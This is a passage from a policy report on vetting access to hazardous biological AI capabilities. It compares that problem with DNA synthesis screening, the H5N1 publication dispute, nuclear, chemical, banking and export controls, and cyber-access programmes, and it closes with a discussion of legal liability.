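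The health department's 2010 guidance was also voluntary. Before issuing it, the department considered two ideas that AI companies now face. Some commenters wanted a list of approved customers, but officials thought this impractical because suppliers would have to share their customer lists and update them too often. Others wanted refused customers to be able to appeal, which officials also rejected because companies could already refuse orders for many reasons. When the government asked for comments again in 2020, respondents still wanted a shared list of cleared customers.

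New guidance in 2023 lowered the recommended minimum length for screening sequences from 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to 50. It also covered universities, resellers and makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's laboratory. It advised suppliers to look for any "sequence of concern", meaning one that contributes to toxicity or to an organism's ability to cause disease, even if no law regulated the organism.

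Voluntary screening was common by then, but its quality varied. In a test published in 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised DNA related to a restricted influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to provide it. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium said that its members had screened correctly and that the test was misleading because the orders came from people linked to well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both sides may have a point, because a respected employer is good evidence that a customer is honest, but someone planning to misuse the DNA could also work for one.

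### Free tools and the cost of being careful

A supplier that screens has to pay for software, an up-to-date list of dangerous sequences, and experts who can investigate a match. Free programs from the non-profits IBBIS and SecureDNA have removed much of the first two costs, so a small supplier no longer has to build or buy its own system. SecureDNA also designed its software to raise few false alarms, which saves staff time.

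Suppliers that use free screening software still have to pay experts to review flagged orders. Suppliers told the government in 2020 that screening was taking a growing share of the cost of short DNA sequences, because DNA kept getting cheaper while expert staff didn't. Acelas and colleagues cite a cost of £73 per flagged customer. At that rate, a supplier that flags one order in 1,000 spends an average of about 7p per order, while one that flags one in 50 spends £1.46, which could be a large part of the profit on a cheap order.

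Careful suppliers can also lose legitimate customers. A scientist in a hurry may choose a company that ships tomorrow without asking for a biosafety certificate, and a startup may not want to explain a secret product. The supplier alone bears these losses, while everyone benefits from preventing an attack. A voluntary standard can therefore work well among companies that care about their reputation and still leave an attacker able to buy from other suppliers.

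Many suppliers therefore want a law that also covers their competitors. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole US market. The companies would benefit from raising their rivals' costs, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, as a risk. But the incentive problem is real, and AI companies that vet biologists could face it too.

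### From voluntary guidance to penalties

The US government first tried to solve the problem through its grants. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), became the basis for a rule that federally funded scientists buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of the US customer base, so most suppliers could not afford to ignore the rule. But suppliers only had to declare their own compliance, and nobody had finished a method for checking those declarations.

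The rule was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a revised version by August. The revision came 15 months late, and in the meantime it was unclear which requirements applied. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* treats the 2024 framework as rescinded. But in October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) still warned suppliers of a tougher standard due that month, although the promised guidance hadn't appeared.

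The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded institutions will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that NIST has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send suppliers test orders. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

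The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. An institution can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against everyone there. This gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing. The approach resembles the plan by Feldman and colleagues to cut off institutions whose staff repeatedly misuse AI, and it could make administrators just as nervous.

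Several experts welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but pointed out gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that it covers only federally funded researchers and leaves out very short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

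Only Congress can cover the private market properly. S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The bill also provides for audits and adversarial testing (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee (Policy Soup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both bills have bipartisan support, and researchers, security experts and former White House officials have called for mandatory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). In mid-November, NTI was urging the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

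*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the philanthropy Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and attackers to be unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That last goal is hard to combine with certification, because a public list that helps honest scientists find certified suppliers also helps attackers work out which other companies to try. A public register of AI companies with approved vetting would have the same drawback.

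Purchasing rules would probably work less well for AI than for DNA. Federally funded biologists are most of the market for American DNA suppliers but only a small part of the market for a general-purpose model, so an AI company could lose all of them without losing much revenue. The rules would put more pressure on companies that sell specialised biological AI tools. The government's other purchases, such as models for its own agencies, might give it more leverage over the large developers.

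### The H5N1 papers

The closest earlier attempt to share hazardous biological knowledge selectively began in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

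In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the main conclusions but leaving out details that would let somebody repeat the work. The board could not enforce this. Officials said they would develop a way for scientists and health workers with a legitimate need to get the missing details. *Science* made its response depend heavily on a written plan for providing that access.

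The case for sharing was strong because health laboratories that collected bird flu samples wanted to know which genetic changes to look for. Many of these laboratories were in countries where the virus was circulating, such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, so the system had to serve foreign scientists from the start. It also needed rules for deciding who qualified, someone to hold the full papers, and a way to stop recipients from passing them on.

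American law made this difficult. Since 1985, government policy had called for federally funded basic research to be either classified or open. Classifying the papers would have kept them from the foreign laboratories that needed them. A federal office that held unclassified copies might have had to release them to anyone who filed a freedom-of-information request. Published research is exempt from US export controls, but research that the government holds back can lose the exemption, so each foreign recipient might have needed a licence.

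The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in April 2012. US officials therefore could not have promised access to his methods on their own authority, even though the US government had funded the work.

The World Health Organization brought together 22 people in Geneva in February 2012, most of them influenza experts. They preferred full publication after a delay, and concluded that nobody could quickly settle who would hold the details and who should receive them. Secrecy was also becoming less realistic because Fouchier had described his findings at a conference the previous September, and reviewers and officials had already read the manuscripts. Sending the methods to hundreds of laboratories would have made a leak likely.

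Without a sharing system, the real choice was between full publication and none. The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the two papers, which explained the risks and benefits more clearly. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

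Officials had about three months between the board's two recommendations to build the system, roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They had to invent an institution, find a legal basis for it and agree on its members while two finished papers were on hold, and they were unlikely to succeed. IBBIS, a private non-profit, controlled access to the sensitive material from the 2025 synthesis-screening paper from the day it was published, which avoided most of these difficulties. An AI access body would similarly need contracts, staff and criteria in place before a developer announced that its newest model had crossed a threshold.

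The US government later did more to control such research before it begins. A July 2026 policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Wain-Hobson writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy now prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's but still allows work done purely on a computer, unless it involves an entity of concern. A scientist could therefore ask an AI model to design a virus that the policy would forbid her to make with federal money.

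### Where the comparison breaks

Pathogens and the DNA that customers order are physical objects, so inspectors can compare a freezer's contents with a list. The check has always been imperfect, because microbes multiply and an inventory may not reveal that somebody has taken a tiny sample. But a laboratory either has permission to hold anthrax or it doesn't. Each DNA order also has a sequence, a customer and a delivery address, so a supplier can compare the sequence with a database and delay shipment while it asks questions.

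Nobody can list hazardous model answers the way the health department lists pathogens, because answers have no such natural unit. Two answers can contain the same instructions in completely different words, and a harmless-looking paragraph may matter only because of what the user learned last week. Counting hazardous answers would also mean little, since a vaccine laboratory might receive thousands of worrying but legitimate answers while an attacker needed only one.

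Screening DNA orders also can't make up for a leak of information. Pannu and colleagues argue that once hazardous AI-generated designs are public, any person, group or country that doesn't comply with screening rules can use them as a blueprint. A government can't recall a design that people have copied the way it can recall a shipment of anthrax, as it did after Dugway.

Hosted AI is easier to monitor than the activities covered by older biological controls. An AI host can examine every request as it arrives, while a DNA supplier rarely learns what happens after delivery and a select agent inspector sees a laboratory only during visits. However, deciding whether a particular AI answer is dangerous is harder. The older controls' checks on people and institutions carry over to AI better than their lists and inventories do.

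The H5N1 dispute was simpler in one respect, because the advisory board could read the two finished papers before deciding who should see them. Anyone who approves a scientist's access to a hazardous AI capability has to decide before the model has generated the answers she will receive.

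## What nuclear, chemical, financial, export and cyber controls show

Outside biology, governments have long shared control of dangerous technologies with private firms. The division of work differs across nuclear power, chemicals, banking, exports and AI models with strong hacking skills. Each arrangement has relied on conditions that biological AI only partly meets.

| | What the state keeps | What firms do | Who pays |
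|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Licensing reactors, setting safety rules, inspecting plants | Run the plants, inspect one another, insure one another | Operators, up to a cap; Congress decides about anything above it |
| Chemicals | Treaty declarations; until 2023, checking plant staff against the terrorist watchlist | Report their chemicals, secure their sites | Firms for security; taxpayers for inspections and watchlist checks |
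| Banking | Writing the rules, publishing sanctions lists, investigating | Identify customers, monitor accounts, report suspicions | Banks and their customers |
| Exports | Listing controlled goods, deciding on licences | Classify products, check buyers, apply for licences | Mostly exporters and universities |
| Hacking-capable AI | Helping to review applicants for the most powerful access | Nearly everything else | Developers and applicants |

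### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects every commercial reactor in the United States, but the industry also inspects itself. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated and told utilities to police their own standards in addition to following the government's. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to.

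In 2010 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was sending about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from utilities, and the rest worked for other utilities and joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks reviewing the plant's data and two more at the plant. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5, and its president revealed every grade to the utilities' chief executives in private. Any chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at that meeting. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

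The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides two layers of coverage for harm to the public. The first is $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for this insurance in 2025. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The law requires an inflation adjustment to this limit every five years, and the current amount comes from the Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023).

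If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, the site's own insurance would pay the first $500 million, and each of the 95 reactors would owe about $15.8 million towards the rest. A utility with ten reactors could pay about $158 million for an accident at another company's plant.

Together the two layers provide about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge for the largest accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing above that, and Congress would decide whether victims got more. Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay the full cost of a potential disaster. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster reportedly exceeded $90 billion, while liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. The pooled money could also arrive slowly,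 since no reactor has to pay more than $24.7 million a year and collecting each reactor's full $158 million would take more than six years.

Supporters reply that victims get a dependable source of money, and the first layer paid out quickly after the Three Mile Island accident. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No US accident has required the second layer.

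Peer pressure worked among these operators partly because each might have to pay for another's mistake. No operator has ever had to, so they probably worried more about how the public would react to an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes utilities' support for INPO to their recognition that any one utility's actions affect them all. The Fukushima accident in Japan spurred Germany to close its own reactors.

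INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the NRC. In the 1980s INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The NRC shut the plant. When the owner submitted a plan to restart it, a panel INPO had convened criticised the plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs. The owner could have ignored the panel if the NRC had lacked the power to keep the plant closed.

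Good INPO grades also saved money, because the mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves could see the grades and charged better-rated sites less. Camacho cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. It's hard to know how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979.

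Newcomers have been slower to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully, while Oklo said it hoped to join. Nieh has cited the industry's safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections. If the NRC relies more on self-policing just as companies outside INPO start running reactors, the least experienced operators could get less scrutiny than established ones.

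Biological AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies make the strongest hosted models, and an attack that involved one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But open-weight developers and university groups, like the reactor start-ups, have little history of working together and less to lose from a rival's failure. Blame would also be harder to assign than after a reactor meltdown, because investigators might never learn which model an attacker used. And AI companies have no pool that makes them pay for one another's accidents, though the law could create one, with or without a cap.

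Utilities also get early warnings, because they can count emergency shutdowns even in years without a serious accident. An AI company may not notice that it has approved an impostor. An AI equivalent of INPO would therefore have to produce its own evidence, perhaps by sending every company the same set of false applications and reading out the results to the chief executives.

### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now binds 193 countries. It defines weapons by purpose, so it bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. It also has three lists of specific chemicals for routine checks. Governments declare the plants that make or use these chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare the declarations with what they find. American companies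 send their figures to the Commerce Department.

The inspections work because chemicals come in measurable quantities and most chemical companies have nothing to hide. The industry helped design the system and supported the treaty. Inspections are less reliable against a government that wants to cheat. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but investigators for the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017.

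A definition based on purpose would suit biological AI, since the same answer can help with a vaccine or a weapon. Rules based on quantities wouldn't carry over, but AI companies could declare facts that inspectors can check, such as how many users have reduced filters and which computers hold the unfiltered model. No international body is ready to receive such declarations, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

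### What happened when CFATS lapsed

The United States also had a programme to keep terrorists away from chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), until Congress let it expire in July 2023. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, describes how the programme worked and what happened after it ended.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) identified about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each high-risk facility had to write and carry out a security plan that met 18 standards, including ones for fences, computer security and background checks. CISA, the part of DHS that protects infrastructure, inspected these facilities and could order them to fix problems.

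Companies could do almost all of this themselves, but they couldn't search the government's terrorist watchlist. DHS regards searching it as an "inherently governmental function". From 2015 a plant could send CISA the names of people who would enter its restricted areas. If someone already held a badge from another federal programme that checked for terrorist ties, such as the credential for transport workers, the plant could accept that instead.

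The watchlist checks were cheap, costing CISA about $500,000 a year. By July 2023 the agency was continuously vetting about 500,000 people, so the annual cost was roughly a dollar per person. Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security* reports that over its lifetime the vetting found more than 10 people with possible ties to terrorism. The programme cost about $4 million over eight years, or at most $400,000 for each person found. Nobody can say how many attacks the checks prevented, because people with possible ties to terrorism may not have been planning one, but the cost seems low for protecting plants whose chemicals could kill people nearby.

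Congress had always authorised CFATS for limited periods. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) quotes Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, warning a month later that the risk was growing every day.

CISA immediately lost its power to make plants report their chemicals, follow their security plans or accept inspections, according to its *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 12(iv)*. It had been vetting about 9,000 names a month. After six months, it estimated that 54,000 people had gained or sought access to sensitive areas without being vetted, according to Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*. If plants kept hiring at that rate, the total had passed 330,000 by the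 time of GAO's report.

The companies wanted the programme back, and the head of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade group, called it "a unique situation where regulators and industry are aligned". Three years later, it had still not been restored. CISA's chemical security staff had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year, and the agency no longer kept its old inspection data in a form that GAO's auditors could readily review. GAO recommended that CISA at least let plants submit names voluntarily. DHS did not agree, although CISA officials had told the auditors that the gap posed significant risks.

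Price-Anderson has an expiry date too, but Congress wrote it so that a lapse would do less damage. The government's authority to cover new reactors runs until the end of 2065, and reactors that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate, even if Congress doesn't renew that authority. A law on biological AI could be written the same way, so that if it expired, officials would stop admitting new laboratories to the most hazardous capabilities but would keep checking the people who already had access.

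The watchlist checks worked mainly because a company could collect names and a government office could answer yes or no. The same is possible for biological AI, and neither side would need a biologist. People who already have FBI clearance to handle select agents could use that clearance, as transport workers used their badges. However, the checks would find only people the government already suspected.

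The number of applicants is a bigger problem. CISA officials worried that a voluntary scheme might attract far more than 3,200 facilities, and that they couldn't plan staffing or budgets without knowing the demand. An agency that offered to vet any biologist who wanted access to AI would have the same difficulty, which is another reason to restrict only a few capabilities.

### Banking

Banks do much more of the state's work than chemical plants did. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, an American bank must identify its customers and monitor their accounts. It must also report suspicious transactions, generally those of $5,000 or more, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), usually within 30 days. The Treasury publishes its sanctions lists, so banks can check most names themselves.

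The bank pays for this work, and in return the law protects it from lawsuits by customers it has reported. It is not allowed to tell customers about these reports. Since 2001, banks that register with FinCEN have also been able to share suspicions about money laundering or terrorism with one another under similar protection. A similar law could protect AI companies that alert one another.

Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Regulators punish banks for failing to report suspicious activity but seldom for filing needless reports. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. With penalties like that, a compliance officer who isn't sure will file. In a model by the economist Előd Takáts, higher fines for missed reports lead banks to file so many that the reports become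 less informative.

The evidence on whether this has happened is mixed. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published a study of 19 of them. In one year, those banks reviewed about 16 million automatic alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up with the bank on about 4% of reports. If that share held for all 19, roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

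The 4% understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank. When Congress's auditors surveyed six federal law-enforcement agencies for a 2020 report, more than 70% of the relevant staff said they had used bank reports in their work. A large database can be useful even if most of its entries never help a case, because an investigator who already has a suspect's name can search for it.

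The same auditors found that compliance took up a larger share of operating expenses at smaller banks, about 2% at each of the three smallest they examined and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Some banks avoid these costs by closing the accounts of customers who are expensive to check, such as charities that work in war zones and small money-transfer firms. An AI company facing large fines might drop small foreign laboratories for the same reason.

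Bank reporting works as well as it does because financial crime is common. Investigators see enough real cases to know what they look like, and a report that seems worthless now may help with a later case. Biological attacks are so rare that most companies would never report a real one, and they could not learn which warnings mattered. If they copied the banks' low threshold, they would mainly report legitimate scientists, such as vaccine researchers. A biological reporting scheme would need a much higher threshold, such as a trained reviewer's specific concern about a person. A request blocked by a filter would not be enough.

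A reporting system for biological AI would also need people who can interpret the reports. The investigators who use FinCEN's reports understand money, and even an ordinary police officer can usually follow a bank statement, but few of them could tell whether a virologist's request was alarming.

### Exports

Under export controls, officials decide whether to grant a licence, and the exporter does most of the preparation. The company works out whether its product is on a control list, asks who will use it and for what, and applies for a licence if it needs one. Commerce Department guidance lists "red flags" for exporters to look for, such as a buyer whose business has no use for the product, or who turns down routine training on an expensive machine. Officials sometimes visit the buyer before or after the sale, but only if the buyer's government allows it.

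That question about the buyer's business would work well for biological AI. A reviewer could ask why a company that makes industrial enzymes wants help with human viruses. Asking takes little effort, and an honest applicant can answer easily.

The "deemed export" rule is less promising. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that shares controlled technology or source code with a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, unless the person is a permanent US resident. A firm can therefore need an export licence to show a design to one of its own foreign engineers.

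Universities avoid most of this because the rule excludes fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. But they can lose the exclusion if a sponsor restricts publication, and it may not cover controlled technology that a company lends them in confidence. The university then has to work out which students and staff may open a file or use a machine. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009 for letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project. Prosecutors charged him under the separate controls on military technology, which treat foreign nationals in much the same way.

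In 2005 Commerce considered making the rule stricter by also looking at people's country of birth, but it dropped the idea the following year after universities objected strongly. An advisory committee it then appointed concluded in 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose and needed replacing, but the rule is still in force. In 2020 Congress's auditors found gaps in training, risk assessment and internal audits at some of the nine universities they visited. University officials told them that government guidance didn't deal well with their circumstances.

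Export control works when officials can describe the item precisely and its destination is a good clue to how someone will use it. An advanced chip-making machine meets both conditions, but biological help from an AI model meets neither very well. The June 2026 order showed that a nationality test is badly suited to a service with users around the world.

The exclusion for publishable research would also be the wrong test for hazardous biology, because it treats open work as safe enough for anyone to see. Both H5N1 teams planned to publish from the start, and those plans alarmed the advisory board.

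### Cyber access programmes

The closest current parallel to vetted biological access is how AI companies already handle cybersecurity capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. When Anthropic later expanded access, it said that no developer that it knew of, including itself, had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

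Anthropic therefore chose the users of Mythos itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and says more than 40 other organisations responsible for important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws. By June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the invitation-only project, according to Fortune (2026).

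On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program that security teams could apply to without an invitation. It has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what each requires.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and writing the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
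| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity or business documents, a description of the work, basic account security | Also evidence of the team's experience, staff background checks and company-controlled devices | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a joint review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
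| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The top tier is the clearest public example of a company and a government vetting AI users together. Anthropic says it reviews every application for that tier "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It doesn't say there whether officials can refuse an applicant or only advise. The tier's first members came from Project Glasswing and, as Anthropic explained in October, moved in without a new approval for current models.

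OpenAI introduced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity to get fewer refusals on security work, and companies can request access for a whole team.

Several features of Anthropic's programme would suit biology. Most applicants need only the lowest tier, so reviewers can spend their time on the few who want more. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait for a decision. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users, all of its restricted workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose access until it complies, which gives administrators a good reason to remove people who have left.

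A security firm can also get approval to work for clients who never use the model. The firm's staff send the requests, and the client receives only a finished report that the staff have reviewed. A vetted biology laboratory could serve small companies in the same way, including start-ups that can't pass the checks themselves. The laboratory would have to judge each client's project, and it would see the client's secrets.

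Anthropic also publishes its main reasons for refusing an organisation, including doubts about its identity, the risk that its government could force it to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. A rejected applicant can therefore guess which reason applied. But the company can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its rules. It also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. This helps an honest firm that forgot a document, but for hazardous biology it would also let an impostor try again every week.

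Reviewing applications is slow even for a rich company. In October Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. By early December the target for Red Team Access was two weeks, and the company said high demand was making those reviews take longer. A biology programme would probably be slower if each project needed a specialist reviewer.

One advantage of cybersecurity over biology is that it has credentials outsiders already trust. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or public credit for a flaw it discovered, and Anthropic can confirm either online. Biologists have publications, biosafety committees and, at a few hundred institutions, select agent registration. These show that a scientist is real and works somewhere reputable, but few show that she can be trusted with a particular kind of hazardous work.

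Software defenders can also use a head start quickly. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed it by the time Anthropic announced the model. Defenders who learn how a virus might evade a vaccine still have to design, test and manufacture a better vaccine. Early access is therefore less useful in biology unless it comes with money for laboratories and factories.

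The largest difference between cyber and biological work is whether anyone can consent to the risk. For most applicants, Red Team Access requires someone with authority over the systems to approve each test in advance. The owner of a computer network can agree to an attack on it, and that agreement is good evidence that the tester is legitimate, but nobody can consent for everyone a modified virus might infect. A biosafety committee is the closest substitute, but it usually belongs to the institution that wants to do the work, so the riskiest biological projects need approval from someone outside that institution.

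## Who is liable and who must report

Suppose a virologist passes an AI company's checks and gets access to its strongest biological model. His university vouched for him, and a shared non-profit verified his identity and job. The company also consulted a federal agency, which raised no objection. Eight months later he makes a pathogen with the model's help and releases it, and people die. American courts haven't decided a case like this, so the best guides are older cases about bombs, blood and vaccines.

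Most victims would sue for negligence. They would have to show that a defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it, and so caused their injuries. State law governs most of these claims, so outcomes could differ by state.

### The researcher and his university

The virologist's own liability is clear. Federal law allows life imprisonment for making a biological weapon, and everyone he injured could sue him. But he could pay only a tiny part of the damage, and liability insurance rarely covers deliberate crimes, so the victims would look for a defendant with more money.

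Employers are usually liable for what their staff do as part of the job, which wouldn't include a secret attack. The victims would therefore argue that the university was careless in vouching for him. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), California's Supreme Court let a student sue school districts that had warmly recommended an administrator without mentioning earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. She said he had molested her at his next school. The court also indicated that an employer who made no positive claims about the administrator would have been less likely to be held liable.

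A university lawyer who knew that case would advise confirming only the virologist's job title. This would protect the university but give the AI company little information. The company could ask narrower questions, such as whether anyone had raised a safety concern about him in the past year, and refuse access if the university wouldn't answer.

The university might also be liable for poor supervision. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a laboratory handling materials like anthrax owes the public reasonable care to keep them from being stolen or released, in a lawsuit brought by the widow of the first person killed by the 2001 anthrax letters. The virologist's victims could rely on that ruling in Florida if he made his pathogen in the university's laboratory, though a public university might have some immunity.

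### The developer

A developer could be held liable even if it followed its own checks, because a court may find a whole industry's usual practice careless. A federal appeals court did so in 1932, in a case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios.

Victims would also have to show that the virologist probably wouldn't have succeeded without the model. In cases about toxic chemicals, some courts accept statistical evidence only if exposure more than doubled the risk, because only then is exposure the more likely cause of a particular illness. Hong and colleagues estimated from a laboratory trial that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. At that rate, ten of every 14 successes would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference is about 29%. If the true figure were 2.62 times, the top of the trial's range, that chance would be about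 62%.

Neither figure applies to a trained virologist using a newer model, and records of what he asked the model would be much better evidence. This gives developers an awkward incentive to delete their records promptly, because doing so may make them harder to sue.

The developer would probably also argue that the virologist's crime, not its own mistake, legally caused the deaths. Federal appeals courts rejected claims against fertiliser makers over the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. But in 2003 a federal judge let claims over the September 11 attacks proceed against airlines and airport security firms, because hijacking was the kind of danger their precautions were supposed to prevent.

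An AI company that vets biologists looks more like the airlines. It runs the checks because somebody might make a weapon, and it has probably said so in public. It would therefore have trouble claiming that nobody could have foreseen an impostor, though that doesn't make it liable for every one.

Other defences are unsettled. US law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but that protection may not cover an AI model's answers, because the model generates them itself. Courts also have not settled whether an AI service counts as a product. If it does, its maker could be liable for defects without having been careless.

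Even victims who won their lawsuits would recover only part of the cost of an outbreak. American courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence, so a restaurant that closed during the outbreak would probably get nothing.

### The shared verifying body

A non-profit that sells nothing can be liable to people it has never dealt with. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an association that inspected blood banks and set standards for them. A man had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984, and the jury found the association 30% responsible because it hadn't recommended a test that could have screened out infected blood.

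A body that verified the virologist could face a similar claim if providers relied on it and it missed a forged document. It would have a better defence if the document was genuine and its contract made the AI company responsible for judging his project. The body would need insurance however the blame was divided, because one large verdict could close it and leave every provider without a verifier.

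### The government

Victims can sue the US government only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many negligence claims, but not those over discretionary decisions, meaning choices that involve policy judgement. Weighing the danger a virologist might pose against the value of his research is probably such a choice.

The immunity is weaker when officials break a fixed rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family claimed that officials had licensed it without receiving safety data that the regulations required. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step.

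This creates a problem for the published criteria that the five senators requested. If a rule required officials to search a particular database before approving anyone, victims could sue when officials failed to do so. If officials were only "consulted", the victims would probably lose. An agency worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its role vague, though Congress could remove that reason by accepting limited liability when officials break the rules.

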